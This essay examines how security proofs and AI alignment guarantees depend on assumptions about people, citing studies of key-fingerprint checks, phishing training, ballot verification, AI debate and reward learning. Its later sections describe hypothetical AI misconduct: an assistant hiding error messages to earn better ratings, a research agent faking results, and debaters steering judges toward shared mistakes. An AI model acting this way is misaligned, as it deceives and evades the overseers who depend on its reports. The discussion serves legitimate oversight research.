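The method's main achievement is to replace a vague assumption about users with an exact one. "The user follows the protocol" covers every step of MP-Auth, but the analysis narrows the assumption to two rules, that she types her password only on the phone and that she compares each payment with her own note. Researchers can test each rule on people, and a bank can decide which advice to give first. Radke and colleagues had to think of their slow connection and grey box themselves, whereas Tamarin searches every run that the model allows. Most of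 the attacks it found here are easy to understand once pointed out, but the proof that no combination of the four rules could make the OK button secure would have been easy to get wrong by hand.

A designer can also use such an analysis to look for a protocol that needs fewer rules. A bank that adopts Cronto for payments relies on its customers to check each one on a second screen. With the extended version of Phoolproof, customers would enter the payment on that second screen instead. They would type more on a phone but would not have to remember to make a comparison.

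## Whether people make the checks that proofs require

A formal proof with a rule-based human assumes that she always follows her rules. Researchers have measured what real people do with three of the checks that such proofs require: comparing two codes, keeping a password from impostors, and reading a printed ballot before casting it.

### Comparing two codes

Two phones that have never been in contact can agree on an encryption key over the internet, but an active adversary between them can agree on a separate key with each phone and read everything they send. To detect this, each phone computes a short code, called a short authentication string, from the messages it has seen, and the owners compare the codes face to face or over a call. If the adversary has swapped a key, the codes should differ.

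The code can't simply be the first 20 bits of a hash of the keys, because the adversary could generate about a million keys of his own until one gave the right code. Vaudenay, in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005), prevents this search by using a commitment scheme:

1. Alice's phone picks a random number of k bits. It sends her public key with a commitment to the key and the number.
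2. Bob's phone replies with a random k-bit number of its own.
3. Alice's phone opens the commitment, which reveals her number.
4. Each phone combines the two numbers into a k-bit code, and Alice and Bob compare the codes.

An adversary who replaces Alice's key must commit to a number before he sees Bob's, and must send Alice a number before he sees hers. Once he has enough information to make the codes agree, he can no longer change either number. Vaudenay proved that, for a k-bit code, one attempt succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k) + ε, where ε is the small chance of breaking the commitment. With three attempts on each side, the main term rises to 9 × 2^(−k). For a 15-bit code, which fits in five digits, that is about 0.03%, the same as the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in three tries. Cryptographers still work on such protocols, and *Security without Trusted Third Parties*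 (2025) uses 20 bits as its example length.

The proof assumes that whoever compares the codes always notices a difference. Suppose instead that a user accepts mismatched codes with probability p. The adversary wins if the codes happen to agree, which has probability 2^(−k), or if they differ and she accepts them anyway. His total chance, leaving out ε, is

p + (1 − p)2^(−k).

With k = 20 and p = 0.05, this probability is 0.0500009, or one in 20 instead of one in a million. Doubling the length of the code to 40 bits would lower it by less than one in a million. To keep the probability below one in 100,000, p would have to be below about nine in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to watch more than 300,000 comparisons of mismatched codes without seeing a mistake.

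The value of p depends partly on how different the codes look. In Vaudenay's protocol, the adversary can't aim for a nearly matching code, for the same reason that he can't aim for a matching one. Only 54 six-digit codes differ from a given code in exactly one digit, so he gets one of these about once in 18,500 attempts. The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp instead use a 60-digit fingerprint of the two users' long-term keys. An adversary can generate keys in advance until he finds one whose fingerprint nearly matches the correct one.

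*The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) measured how often such near matches fool people. Each of 162 participants compared 20 pairs of codes, all 20, 40 or 60 digits long. Twelve pairs were identical, four were unrelated, and four differed only in one block of five digits just after the middle, where people pay least attention. The table shows how often participants accepted the near matches, and how much computing an adversary would need to produce one, assuming the app hashes each key 5,200 times to slow him down.

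| Length of code | Work to find a near match | Time at a billion steps a second | Near matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 2^29 steps | half a second | 13% |
| 40 digits | 2^62 steps | 170 years | 31% |
| 60 digits | 2^95 steps | 1.7 trillion years | 44% |

Participants rarely rejected matching codes, at any length. The researchers conclude that the fingerprints in Signal and WhatsApp give considerably less security than people usually assume. They are weaker than designed, since finding a near match takes 100,000 times less work than finding a full one, but the 2^95 steps required are still far out of reach for almost any attacker. The result is more worrying for 20-digit codes, where the attack takes almost no computation and works about one time in eight.

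People also differed widely in how many near matches they caught. In the 60-digit group, 39% caught all four and 31% caught none. A single value of p therefore doesn't show that the check would hardly protect a large group of users.

Miss rates are lower with other formats and other alterations. On Mechanical Turk, people missed about 10% of near matches written in hexadecimal (digits and the letters A to F), 6% of those in decimal digits, and 3% of those written as nonsense sentences. In a thesis on word-based and numerical codes, Livsey found that participants were good at spotting altered ones. Designers have also tried pictures. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) tested eight formats in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* In studies of pairing two devices, such as a phone and a headset, comparing numbers has consistently led to fewer dangerous errors than other methods.

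Participants in all these experiments saw two codes and had to say whether they matched. A user of a messaging app must first find the codes and know why they matter. When Schröder and colleagues asked 28 computer science students to verify a contact's key in Signal, 21 failed. Peter Gutmann looked for evidence that people make such checks in daily use at two large organisations, where several thousand computer-literate users logged in to servers with SSH. On first contact, SSH shows the server's fingerprint so that the user can check it against a trusted copy. Staff at the two organisations could not recall anyone ever doing so. For someone who accepts the fingerprint without checking it, p is 1, and the code gives no protection, whatever its length.

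### Keeping a password from impostors

A password login is safe from impostors only if the user never types her password into a fake page, which is roughly the rule that Basin and colleagues call NoTellExcept. Many employers try to teach this rule by sending staff fake phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks the link.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. In 2023 the centre sent eight rounds of fake emails to 19,789 employees, each randomly assigned to one of five groups for the whole trial. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, either as text or as an interactive exercise.

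Training made little difference. Averaged over the trial's ten emails, 13.8% of recipients in the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% in the training groups (a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding). The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight rounds, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

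An attacker usually needs only one victim. If he writes to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% at the control group's average rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate.

Part of the explanation is that most people in the training groups got very little training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, about 10% of recipients in a typical round. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had left one unfinished, while each static page that someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that interactive exercises teach people something, but warn that people who finish may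 differ from people who don't. This warning seems important to me because answering every question in an exercise takes more patience than pressing a button under a page of text.

The centre also makes all staff take an online security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken it and whether they clicked.

In other randomised workplace trials, the benefit of training was also small at best. In 2014, Deanna Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect over three rounds of emails. In 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues reported a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, in which people who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a smaller trial in 2024, Lain's team found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for clicking again worked just as well. This suggests that people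 improved because they were reminded of the risk rather than because of what the training taught them.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people make the check that a login proof requires. Some people who click would notice the fake page before typing a password, and some who don't click never read the email. The centre also configured its filters to let the emails through, whereas filters would stop some real attacks. These limits make the absolute rates uncertain, but they affect trained and untrained staff alike, so they don't explain why the gap between the two groups is so small.

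Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical defences instead. A password manager fills in a password only on the website where the user saved it, so it won't fill one in on a lookalike page. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that stays on the user's device or in her password manager. When she logs in, the device signs a challenge from the website, and the signature is valid only for that website's address. The user has no password to give away, and the device in effect obeys NoTellExcept for her.

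The trial did not test these tools, so the case for them is based on how they work. They also protect only the login, so an employee can still open an infected attachment or pay a forged invoice. If a website accepts a password when the passkey fails, an impostor can still ask the user for that password.

### Reading the printed ballot

Many American voters make their choices on a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count. Officials can check the scanner by counting a sample of the paper by hand. But if malware makes the device print the wrong name, the hand count will confirm the wrong result. Only the voter knows whom she chose, so the election's security depends on enough voters comparing the printout with their choices and reporting errors. Basin and colleagues call this comparison ICompare.

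For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 visitors that they were testing the usability of a new voting machine. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's recent midterm election, and the machine altered one contest on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

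| Instruction to voters | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and "official record" | 13 | 100% | 38% |
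| List of candidates to vote for, and "have you reviewed?" | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The groups are small, and only the last row's reporting rate differs significantly from the rate without instructions. Still, the fourth row shows that people can look without checking, since nearly everyone looked but only 16% reported the error.

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated the decision to look from the ability to find an error. Their 108 participants in Houston voted from a list of candidates, and the machine then altered either one contest or 40% of them. Only 25 people examined the printout, and 19 of them found at least one error. Repeated spoken and on-screen reminders raised the share who examined it from 2% to 44%. Kortum and colleagues concluded that voters can detect errors if they look, and that officials should concentrate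 on getting them to look.

The Michigan results are less encouraging. Among voters without instructions, 36 looked at the printout and six reported the error. Kortum's participants, by contrast, had a list to check against, and many of their ballots contained several errors. The list seems to matter a lot, because reporting in Michigan also rose sharply when voters had one. A later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), required everyone to compare the printout with their list, and participants made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. People can therefore make the comparison almost perfectly when someone gives them a written list and tells them to look for changes. A voter without notes has to rely on memory, and choices for minor offices near the bottom of the ballot are harder to remember.

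How many voters need to notice depends on the margin of victory. Suppose that n people vote, the winner's margin is a share m of the votes, and voters catch and correct a share d of the altered ballots. To reverse the result, the attacker needs about nm/2 altered ballots to survive, so he has to alter nm/(2(1 − d)). The share of all voters who report a problem is then

md/(2(1 − d)).

In an election with a margin of 0.5%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain at the 6.6% reporting rate that Bernhard and colleagues measured when voters got no instructions. At a reporting rate of 86%, one in 67 would complain. If officials investigated only when 1% of voters complained, voters would have to catch 80% of the altered ballots. They would have to catch only 17% if just one voter in 20 used the machines and officials acted when 1% of those users complained, because the attacker would then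 have to alter a much larger share of their ballots.

Experts disagree about how much evidence a few complaints provide. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can gain confidence in the machines through reasonable audits. As Kortum and colleagues describe his argument, officials can isolate and examine a machine once a single voter catches it cheating. Bernhard and colleagues reply, in effect, that officials can't tell whether the machine cheated, the voter made a mistake, or the voter lied. If one complaint were enough to stop a machine, anyone could disrupt an election by complaining. Taking one machine out of service may be worth that risk, but rerunning an election because of a few voters' complaints is much harder to justify.

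In November 2023, a coding mistake in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, swapped the printed votes on whether to keep two judges, so that a yes for one and a no for the other came out reversed. The county executive said that voters first noticed the problem on the printouts, according to WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges* (2023). The county's tests before the election had missed it (Spotlight PA, 2024). So some voters do check their printouts, and they can find errors that official tests miss. But the mistake affected everyone in the county who split their vote between the judges, so even a low rate of noticing would have exposed it. The same rate might not expose an attacker who altered far fewer ballots.

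The response also shows how officials can weaken the check. Votebeat (2023) reported that a judge let the county keep using the machines while poll workers warned voters about the problem. A county official said that only the printout was wrong and that the count would be accurate. The official was in effect asking voters to accept a printout that didn't match their choices, which would also let a cheating machine go undetected.

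### Why people skip the checks

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) gives designers a checklist for finding where a check fails. Users who receive a warning or instruction must notice it, keep paying attention to it, understand it, know what to do about it, and remember and apply that knowledge when the time comes. They must also be motivated and able to act. Distractions or an attacker can interfere.

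The mock election had failures at several of these points. Eleven of the 30 voters who had a sign never noticed it. When asked about reviewing the printout, one voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right", apparently not understanding that the paper was what counted. Three others said they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election. Each failure needs a different remedy, such as a spoken prompt, a clearer explanation or a procedure for replacing a ballot.

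Cranor presents the framework as a checklist, not a precise model of how people think, and deliberately leaves the links between its parts vague. The framework can't predict what share of voters will check. Its first recommendation is to keep people out of the loop wherever software can do the job well enough, as a passkey does for logins. Software can't take over the voter's check of a ballot, because only the voter knows what she meant to choose.

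In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham used interviews with 17 employees of two large companies to explain what motivates people to follow security rules. They argued that employees weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefits, and tolerate only a limited amount of effort on the employer's behalf. Once they reach that limit, they take the easier route. Each new rule therefore makes people less likely to follow the others, even if it takes little effort on its own.

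The hospital trial partly tests this idea. If training pages used up people's patience, employees should have completed fewer of them as the months went by. They completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat sessions, so Ho and colleagues found no sign of fatigue. But clinical staff busy with other work may have had no patience left even for the first page, and the completion rates would look the same.

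Cormac Herley made the stronger claim, in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), that ignoring security advice is often rational. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes each user more than about one second a day takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. People who write security advice rarely do this calculation, because users are the ones who spend the time.

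Herley's argument fits the ballot check well. In Michigan, voters who noticed the error took 121 seconds on average between printing and casting their ballot, and the others took 43. Across a precinct of 1,000 voters, the extra 78 seconds each would add up to about 22 hours. A voter who checks protects her own vote, but most of the benefit of exposing a rigged machine goes to everyone else. It may be reasonable for her to skip the check even if the election's security depends on it. The same is true of a hospital employee, since much of the harm from a stolen password falls on the hospital and its patients.

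Comparing codes may well still be worth the time of a journalist whose messages a government wants to read, because she stands to lose far more than the average user. The argument also doesn't explain why a single spoken sentence had such a large effect in the polling place. Many voters seem simply not to have thought of the check, rather than to have considered and rejected it.

### From the laboratory to a real attack

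In *Real Users Simulated Attacks*, Cranor (2017) distinguishes three ways of studying people at risk. Researchers can give participants an imaginary security task, give them some other real task and simulate an attack on it, or observe people's ordinary activity and the risks that arise naturally. Cranor points out that participants in the second case are still doing a task assigned for the study.

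The code comparisons were tasks of the first kind. Participants knew they were there to compare codes, and eight of the 20 pairs didn't match. In ordinary use almost every pair matches, so people have less reason to keep looking. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often users would catch an attack, and Gutmann's enquiry suggests the overstatement could be very large.

The researchers hid the mock election's purpose from participants, which makes the measured rates more believable, but nothing was at stake. Voters might read their printouts more carefully in a real election, or less carefully with a queue behind them. In another study, researchers asked voters at a polling place in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a primary in May 2018, to review a blank copy of the ballot they had just cast. According to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, most didn't notice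 when the copy had the wrong contests or lacked some. These voters had just taken part in a real election, so low stakes can't be the whole reason for the poor results in Michigan. However, their task tested memory, which is harder than reading a ballot before casting it.

Phishing research provides the clearest comparison between settings. In laboratory studies, volunteers often spent several minutes on the training material and became better at recognising phishing. At the hospital, most employees closed the page within seconds, and training lowered the click rate by less than two percentage points. The laboratory studies may well have been right about how training can help people who pay attention, but they could not show how many employees would pay attention.

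Even a rate measured in the field can be too optimistic for a security proof, because the adversary may use any strategy. Bernhard and colleagues note that malware could target voters who are less likely to notice altered ballots, possibly those who leave contests blank or use large text. Similarly, a phishing attacker can choose the most effective message. At the hospital, the average click rate among trained staff was about 12%, but about 31% of recipients clicked on the email about the vacation policy, with or without training. An attacker who knew this would send that email.

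## Assumptions about people in proposed guarantees for AI systems

The trials of code comparison, phishing training and ballot checking all tested whether people notice that something is wrong. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI systems honest depend on the same ability. They come with theorems that each include a model of a person.

### What an alignment guarantee promises

An alignment guarantee is a bound, proved or at least argued for, on how often or how badly an AI system will act against people's interests or deceive them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The outline is for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence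 that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument is that training keeps the agent's share of mistakes below some small number ε, and that effective sabotage would take more bad actions than this allows.

Buhl and colleagues, who wrote the sketch at the UK AI Security Institute, don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. One requirement is "good human input", meaning that the judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, so a system can learn the wrong behaviour if people approve of it. Researchers have modelled these people as judges of a debate, as choosers between two behaviours, and as observers who form beliefs about what the system did.

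### The judge in a debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and the other system, Bob, picks that half. After about twenty halvings, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

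Irving and colleagues proved a general theorem by replacing the judge with H, a fast program that reads a statement and returns true or false. If both sides play perfectly, debate with this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Hopper and Blum had also written their user as a program called H, and in both cases the program differs from a person. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In their view, debate works once judges are good enough, but whether people are that good is an open question.

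*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle that the judge consults. The oracle's answers to the same question may differ, but each is an independent draw. In one example, an AI system reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out because of a flaw, and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

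The number of human answers needed is large, though it does not grow with the length of the review. Under the paper's formula, settling one dispute takes about 20 million answers, even if the final result is no more sensitive to human judgement than a single answer would be. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce them. The answers would also have to come from many people, because someone who hears the same question again will usually give the same answer. Canetti and colleagues relied on this tendency when they assumed that a user always answers the same puzzle the same way.

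An honest debater can still lose if his opponent hides an error where neither of them can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of her claims is false. But he can't show which one, because that would require factoring the number.

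*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task to giving a probability for each claim. Alice earns rewards by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. Human judgement settles the last round. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a one in ten chance of being false, and Alice has no wrong probability to identify. According to the theorem, Bob can find such probabilities with a limited amount of extra computing. The bound on that computing includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is about a billion for ten claims, so it is useful only when debaters split arguments into a few claims at a time. Three of the coauthors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects it.

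In both of these papers, an answer counts as correct if an enormous procedure that consults the human oracle at every step would produce it. If people are wrong about a step, the procedure gives a false answer, and a debate that works as intended gives the same answer without contradicting the theorem. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two competing systems with one, but its protocols also cover computations that consult an oracle.

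### Eleven judges and a shared mistake

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. If each judge is wrong about 10% of questions, the vote helps more when the judges are wrong about different questions.

| Where the errors fall | One judge wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each judge | 10% | 0.03% | almost never |
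| Half on questions that mislead everyone | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All on questions that mislead everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Testing judges individually gives the same figure, 10%, in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to give several judges the same questions with known answers.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. In one check in their sketch, a copy of the system debates the agent's finished research paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if the judges find it true in every debate. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, the chance that it passes three debates is 0.1%. But if the paper exploits a mistake that all the judges share, the extra debates add no protection.

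Training can also make shared mistakes more common, because it rewards a system for finding them. Suppose one question in twenty misleads everyone. A system that chooses its questions at random will fool the panel 5% of the time. If it can consider 20 unrelated questions and tell which ones mislead people, it will find at least one 64% of the time, or 99% of the time with 100 questions.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives some evidence of this kind of ability. In the study, conversational AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people who had strong incentives to persuade. This doesn't show that current models can find questions that mislead a whole panel, because a system can persuade people by telling the truth. But influencing how people respond is part of what such a search requires.

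In a debate, however, an equally persuasive opponent can point out the trick. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where this is true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such experiment, with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Even after this improvement, and even if such judges erred independently, a majority of eleven would be right only about 70% of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test for that rise gave p = 1.0, which is no evidence of a benefit.

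Weaker AI models did not correct their judgements in the same way. This matters for Buhl and colleagues' safety case because its judges are mostly simulated. The safety case therefore needs one assumption about people's errors and another about the errors of the program that imitates them.

Earlier experiments may have made oversight look easier than it will be. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show simple methods succeeding. They found that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

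### The person as a noisy chooser

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A program then infers how much they value each kind of behaviour, and the system learns to produce the behaviour with the highest inferred value. This inference requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on their values.

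The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the first option is worth G1 to a person and the second G2, she picks the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(G1 − G2))),

where β measures how consistent she is. With β = 1, she picks an option worth two points more about 88% of the time. The program reverses the calculation, so when it sees a choice 88% of the time, it infers a difference of two points. With enough comparisons, it can work out the value of every behaviour up to a constant, which is all it needs to find the best one.

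Some errors in this model are harmless. If the true β is 2 and the program assumes 1, it estimates every difference in value between options at twice its true size but still ranks the options correctly. Other errors change the ranking. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can look only a few steps ahead. She walks towards a small nearby reward because she hasn't seen a larger one further away. A program that models her as a noisily rational planner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A program with the right model of the person's irrationality could usually allow for it.

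*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the problem more generally and shows that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want, with how wrong depending on the kind of error in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias in someone's behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values if an adversary designs the bias. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, though, the error in the inferred values grows only in proportion to the error in the model. A guarantee based on this result would depend on whether those assumptions still hold when the AI system can influence the choices it learns from.

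Better data on choices would not remove the need for an assumption. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a program can't learn both what a person values and how she chooses from her behaviour alone. Someone who always takes the cake may love cake, or she may hate it and reliably pick what she hates. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the designer has to rule out the second by assumption.

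### What the person believes

A person who compares two behaviours often sees only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the user reads afterwards. If the log is empty, the assistant either skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the message.

Suppose the user values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible message at −4, and a hidden failure at −5 because it is harder to repair. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure rather than a skipped installation, she rates the empty log at −0.5. An assistant that has failed therefore gets a better rating by hiding the message (−0.5) than by showing it (−4), and training teaches it to hide messages. Showing the message gets the better rating only if she puts the chance above 80%. At 90%, for example,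 she rates the empty log at −4.5.

In the hidden failure with the trusting user, the rating exceeds the true value by 4.5 points, a difference Lang and colleagues call the overestimation error. A system shows "deceptive inflation" compared with another system if its average overestimation error is larger and people also rate it higher. The assistant that hides messages meets this definition with the trusting user but not with the suspicious user, because she rates it lower than an assistant that shows them. The assistant does the same thing in both cases, so a designer can't tell whether it is deceptive in this sense without knowing what the user believes.

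The opposite mistake is possible too. A user who suspects that silence means nothing was done may push the assistant to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse actual result to avoid being underrated. They proved that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, a system that gets the best ratings without being the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best system that is rated lower. They allow the person any beliefs, but assume that she is noisily rational given those beliefs. They accept that people aren't, and argue that the assumption is optimistic, so real problems may well be worse.

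A program given the person's beliefs can only partly correct for them. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so the person's ratings can't show how much she minds having them off. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user in four cases. The standard method never found the best action, while a method given the user's beliefs found it in three cases. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings would not be enough to determine the answer.

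They also proved that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would completely determine those values. The size of the error in the values depends on a factor that grows when observations barely distinguish one set of values from another. This factor has to be worked out for the task before anyone can say how small the error will be.

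*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present, since nobody forms a probability for every possible state of a computer. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program given the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball can attribute their approval to grasping and train the hand to do that.

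Lang and Forré consider an exact model of such beliefs unrealistic, since nobody has a list of the features people use. They propose a "covering" model, which may be wrong in detail but can express every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. In their example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid with a button in it, and the person watches from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the model also includes the fact that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, it recovers her values completely. Without that fact, two different sets of values produce the same ratings.

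They suggest building covering models from large AI models but have not tried it. The description of the person would then come from the same kind of system whose honesty is in question, so someone would have to check it against real people.

### Can a proof do without the model?

The security proofs that have held up best make no assumption about what the user does. Canetti and colleagues' security definition holds however people choose passwords, and Phoolproof protects a payment even if the computer is infected and the user is untrained. An alignment guarantee of this kind would be very attractive, but a guarantee against deception can't avoid assumptions about people, because deception depends on what somebody believes.

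Only a perfect system could guarantee that it will never cause anyone to overestimate it, whatever they believe, because someone who takes every log as proof of a perfect result will overestimate any system that falls short of one. To write a guarantee that an imperfect system can meet, a designer has to exclude some beliefs, which means assuming that users don't hold them.

The assumption can still be much weaker than a full model of the user. In the empty log example, the designer needs to assume only that a user who sees an empty log thinks a hidden failure is at least 80% likely. This resembles Basin and colleagues' rule-based human, who obeys one rule and may otherwise do anything. The designer could also remove the need for this assumption by having separate software, which the assistant can't alter, write every error to the log. An empty log could then no longer hide a failure, but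 the user would still have to read the log and understand it.

Guarantees about other harms can leave out people's beliefs. Whether an agent can send data out of a sealed datacentre depends on cables and software, not on what anyone thinks of the agent. Buhl and colleagues rely on the datacentre to limit what the agent can do, but sealing it can't ensure that the agent's research is true, so people outside still have to decide whether to believe the agent's papers.

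### Error rates and chosen questions

An error rate for judges can understate the danger from well-chosen questions, just as the hospital's average click rate understated the danger from a well-chosen email. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, and points out that this fraction depends on the set of questions. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might still steer most of their disputes toward that 1%.

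The post proposes protecting the result by letting Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size. One reader objected that Bob might use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the topic, so that Alice couldn't defend even a true claim. The rule also works only if the designers counted the right questions when they set ε.

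*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger when AI agents do safety research. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes.

Bad actions can cluster even when the estimate of their average rate is correct. Suppose a run of the research agent consists of 200 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in 25,000 contains at least ten. Without independence, every fifth run could contain ten bad actions and the others none, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues plan to reset the datacentre between runs to stop the agent coordinating across them, but a reset doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run.

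### Failures that nobody notices

Von Ahn and colleagues could argue that a website can replace a broken CAPTCHA without harm to its past uses. The website's operators will also often notice that bots have got in, because spam appears. A failed debate is harder to detect, because a judge who accepts a false argument believes the method has worked.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under the conditions of their 2025 theorem, developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. But human judges set the reward in the last round. If they share a mistake, a system that has learned to give the answer they believe can earn as much reward as one that has learned to give the correct answer.

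The harm may also continue after the failure is fixed. Buhl and colleagues hope that systems covered by such a case could do safety research for more powerful ones. If a false result passes the check, replacing the judges afterwards doesn't correct the decisions people have already based on that result.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for often justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies especially to assumptions about people. A human error rate measured with last year's model may underestimate the rate with a more persuasive one, much as a CAPTCHA's pass rates stop being useful when programs improve. The objection applies less to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues than to most, because it includes continued training and monitoring after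 deployment, but that training relies on the same human judgements.

### Working with an imperfect model

Researchers who propose these guarantees can reply that they can at least test an explicit assumption. A developer who trusts the reviewers also relies on an error rate, but never states it. The assumption is easier to test in debate than in phishing, because the developer can look at the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. If experts re-examine 300 of these questions, chosen at random, and find no mistakes by the judge, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate on such questions is below 1%.

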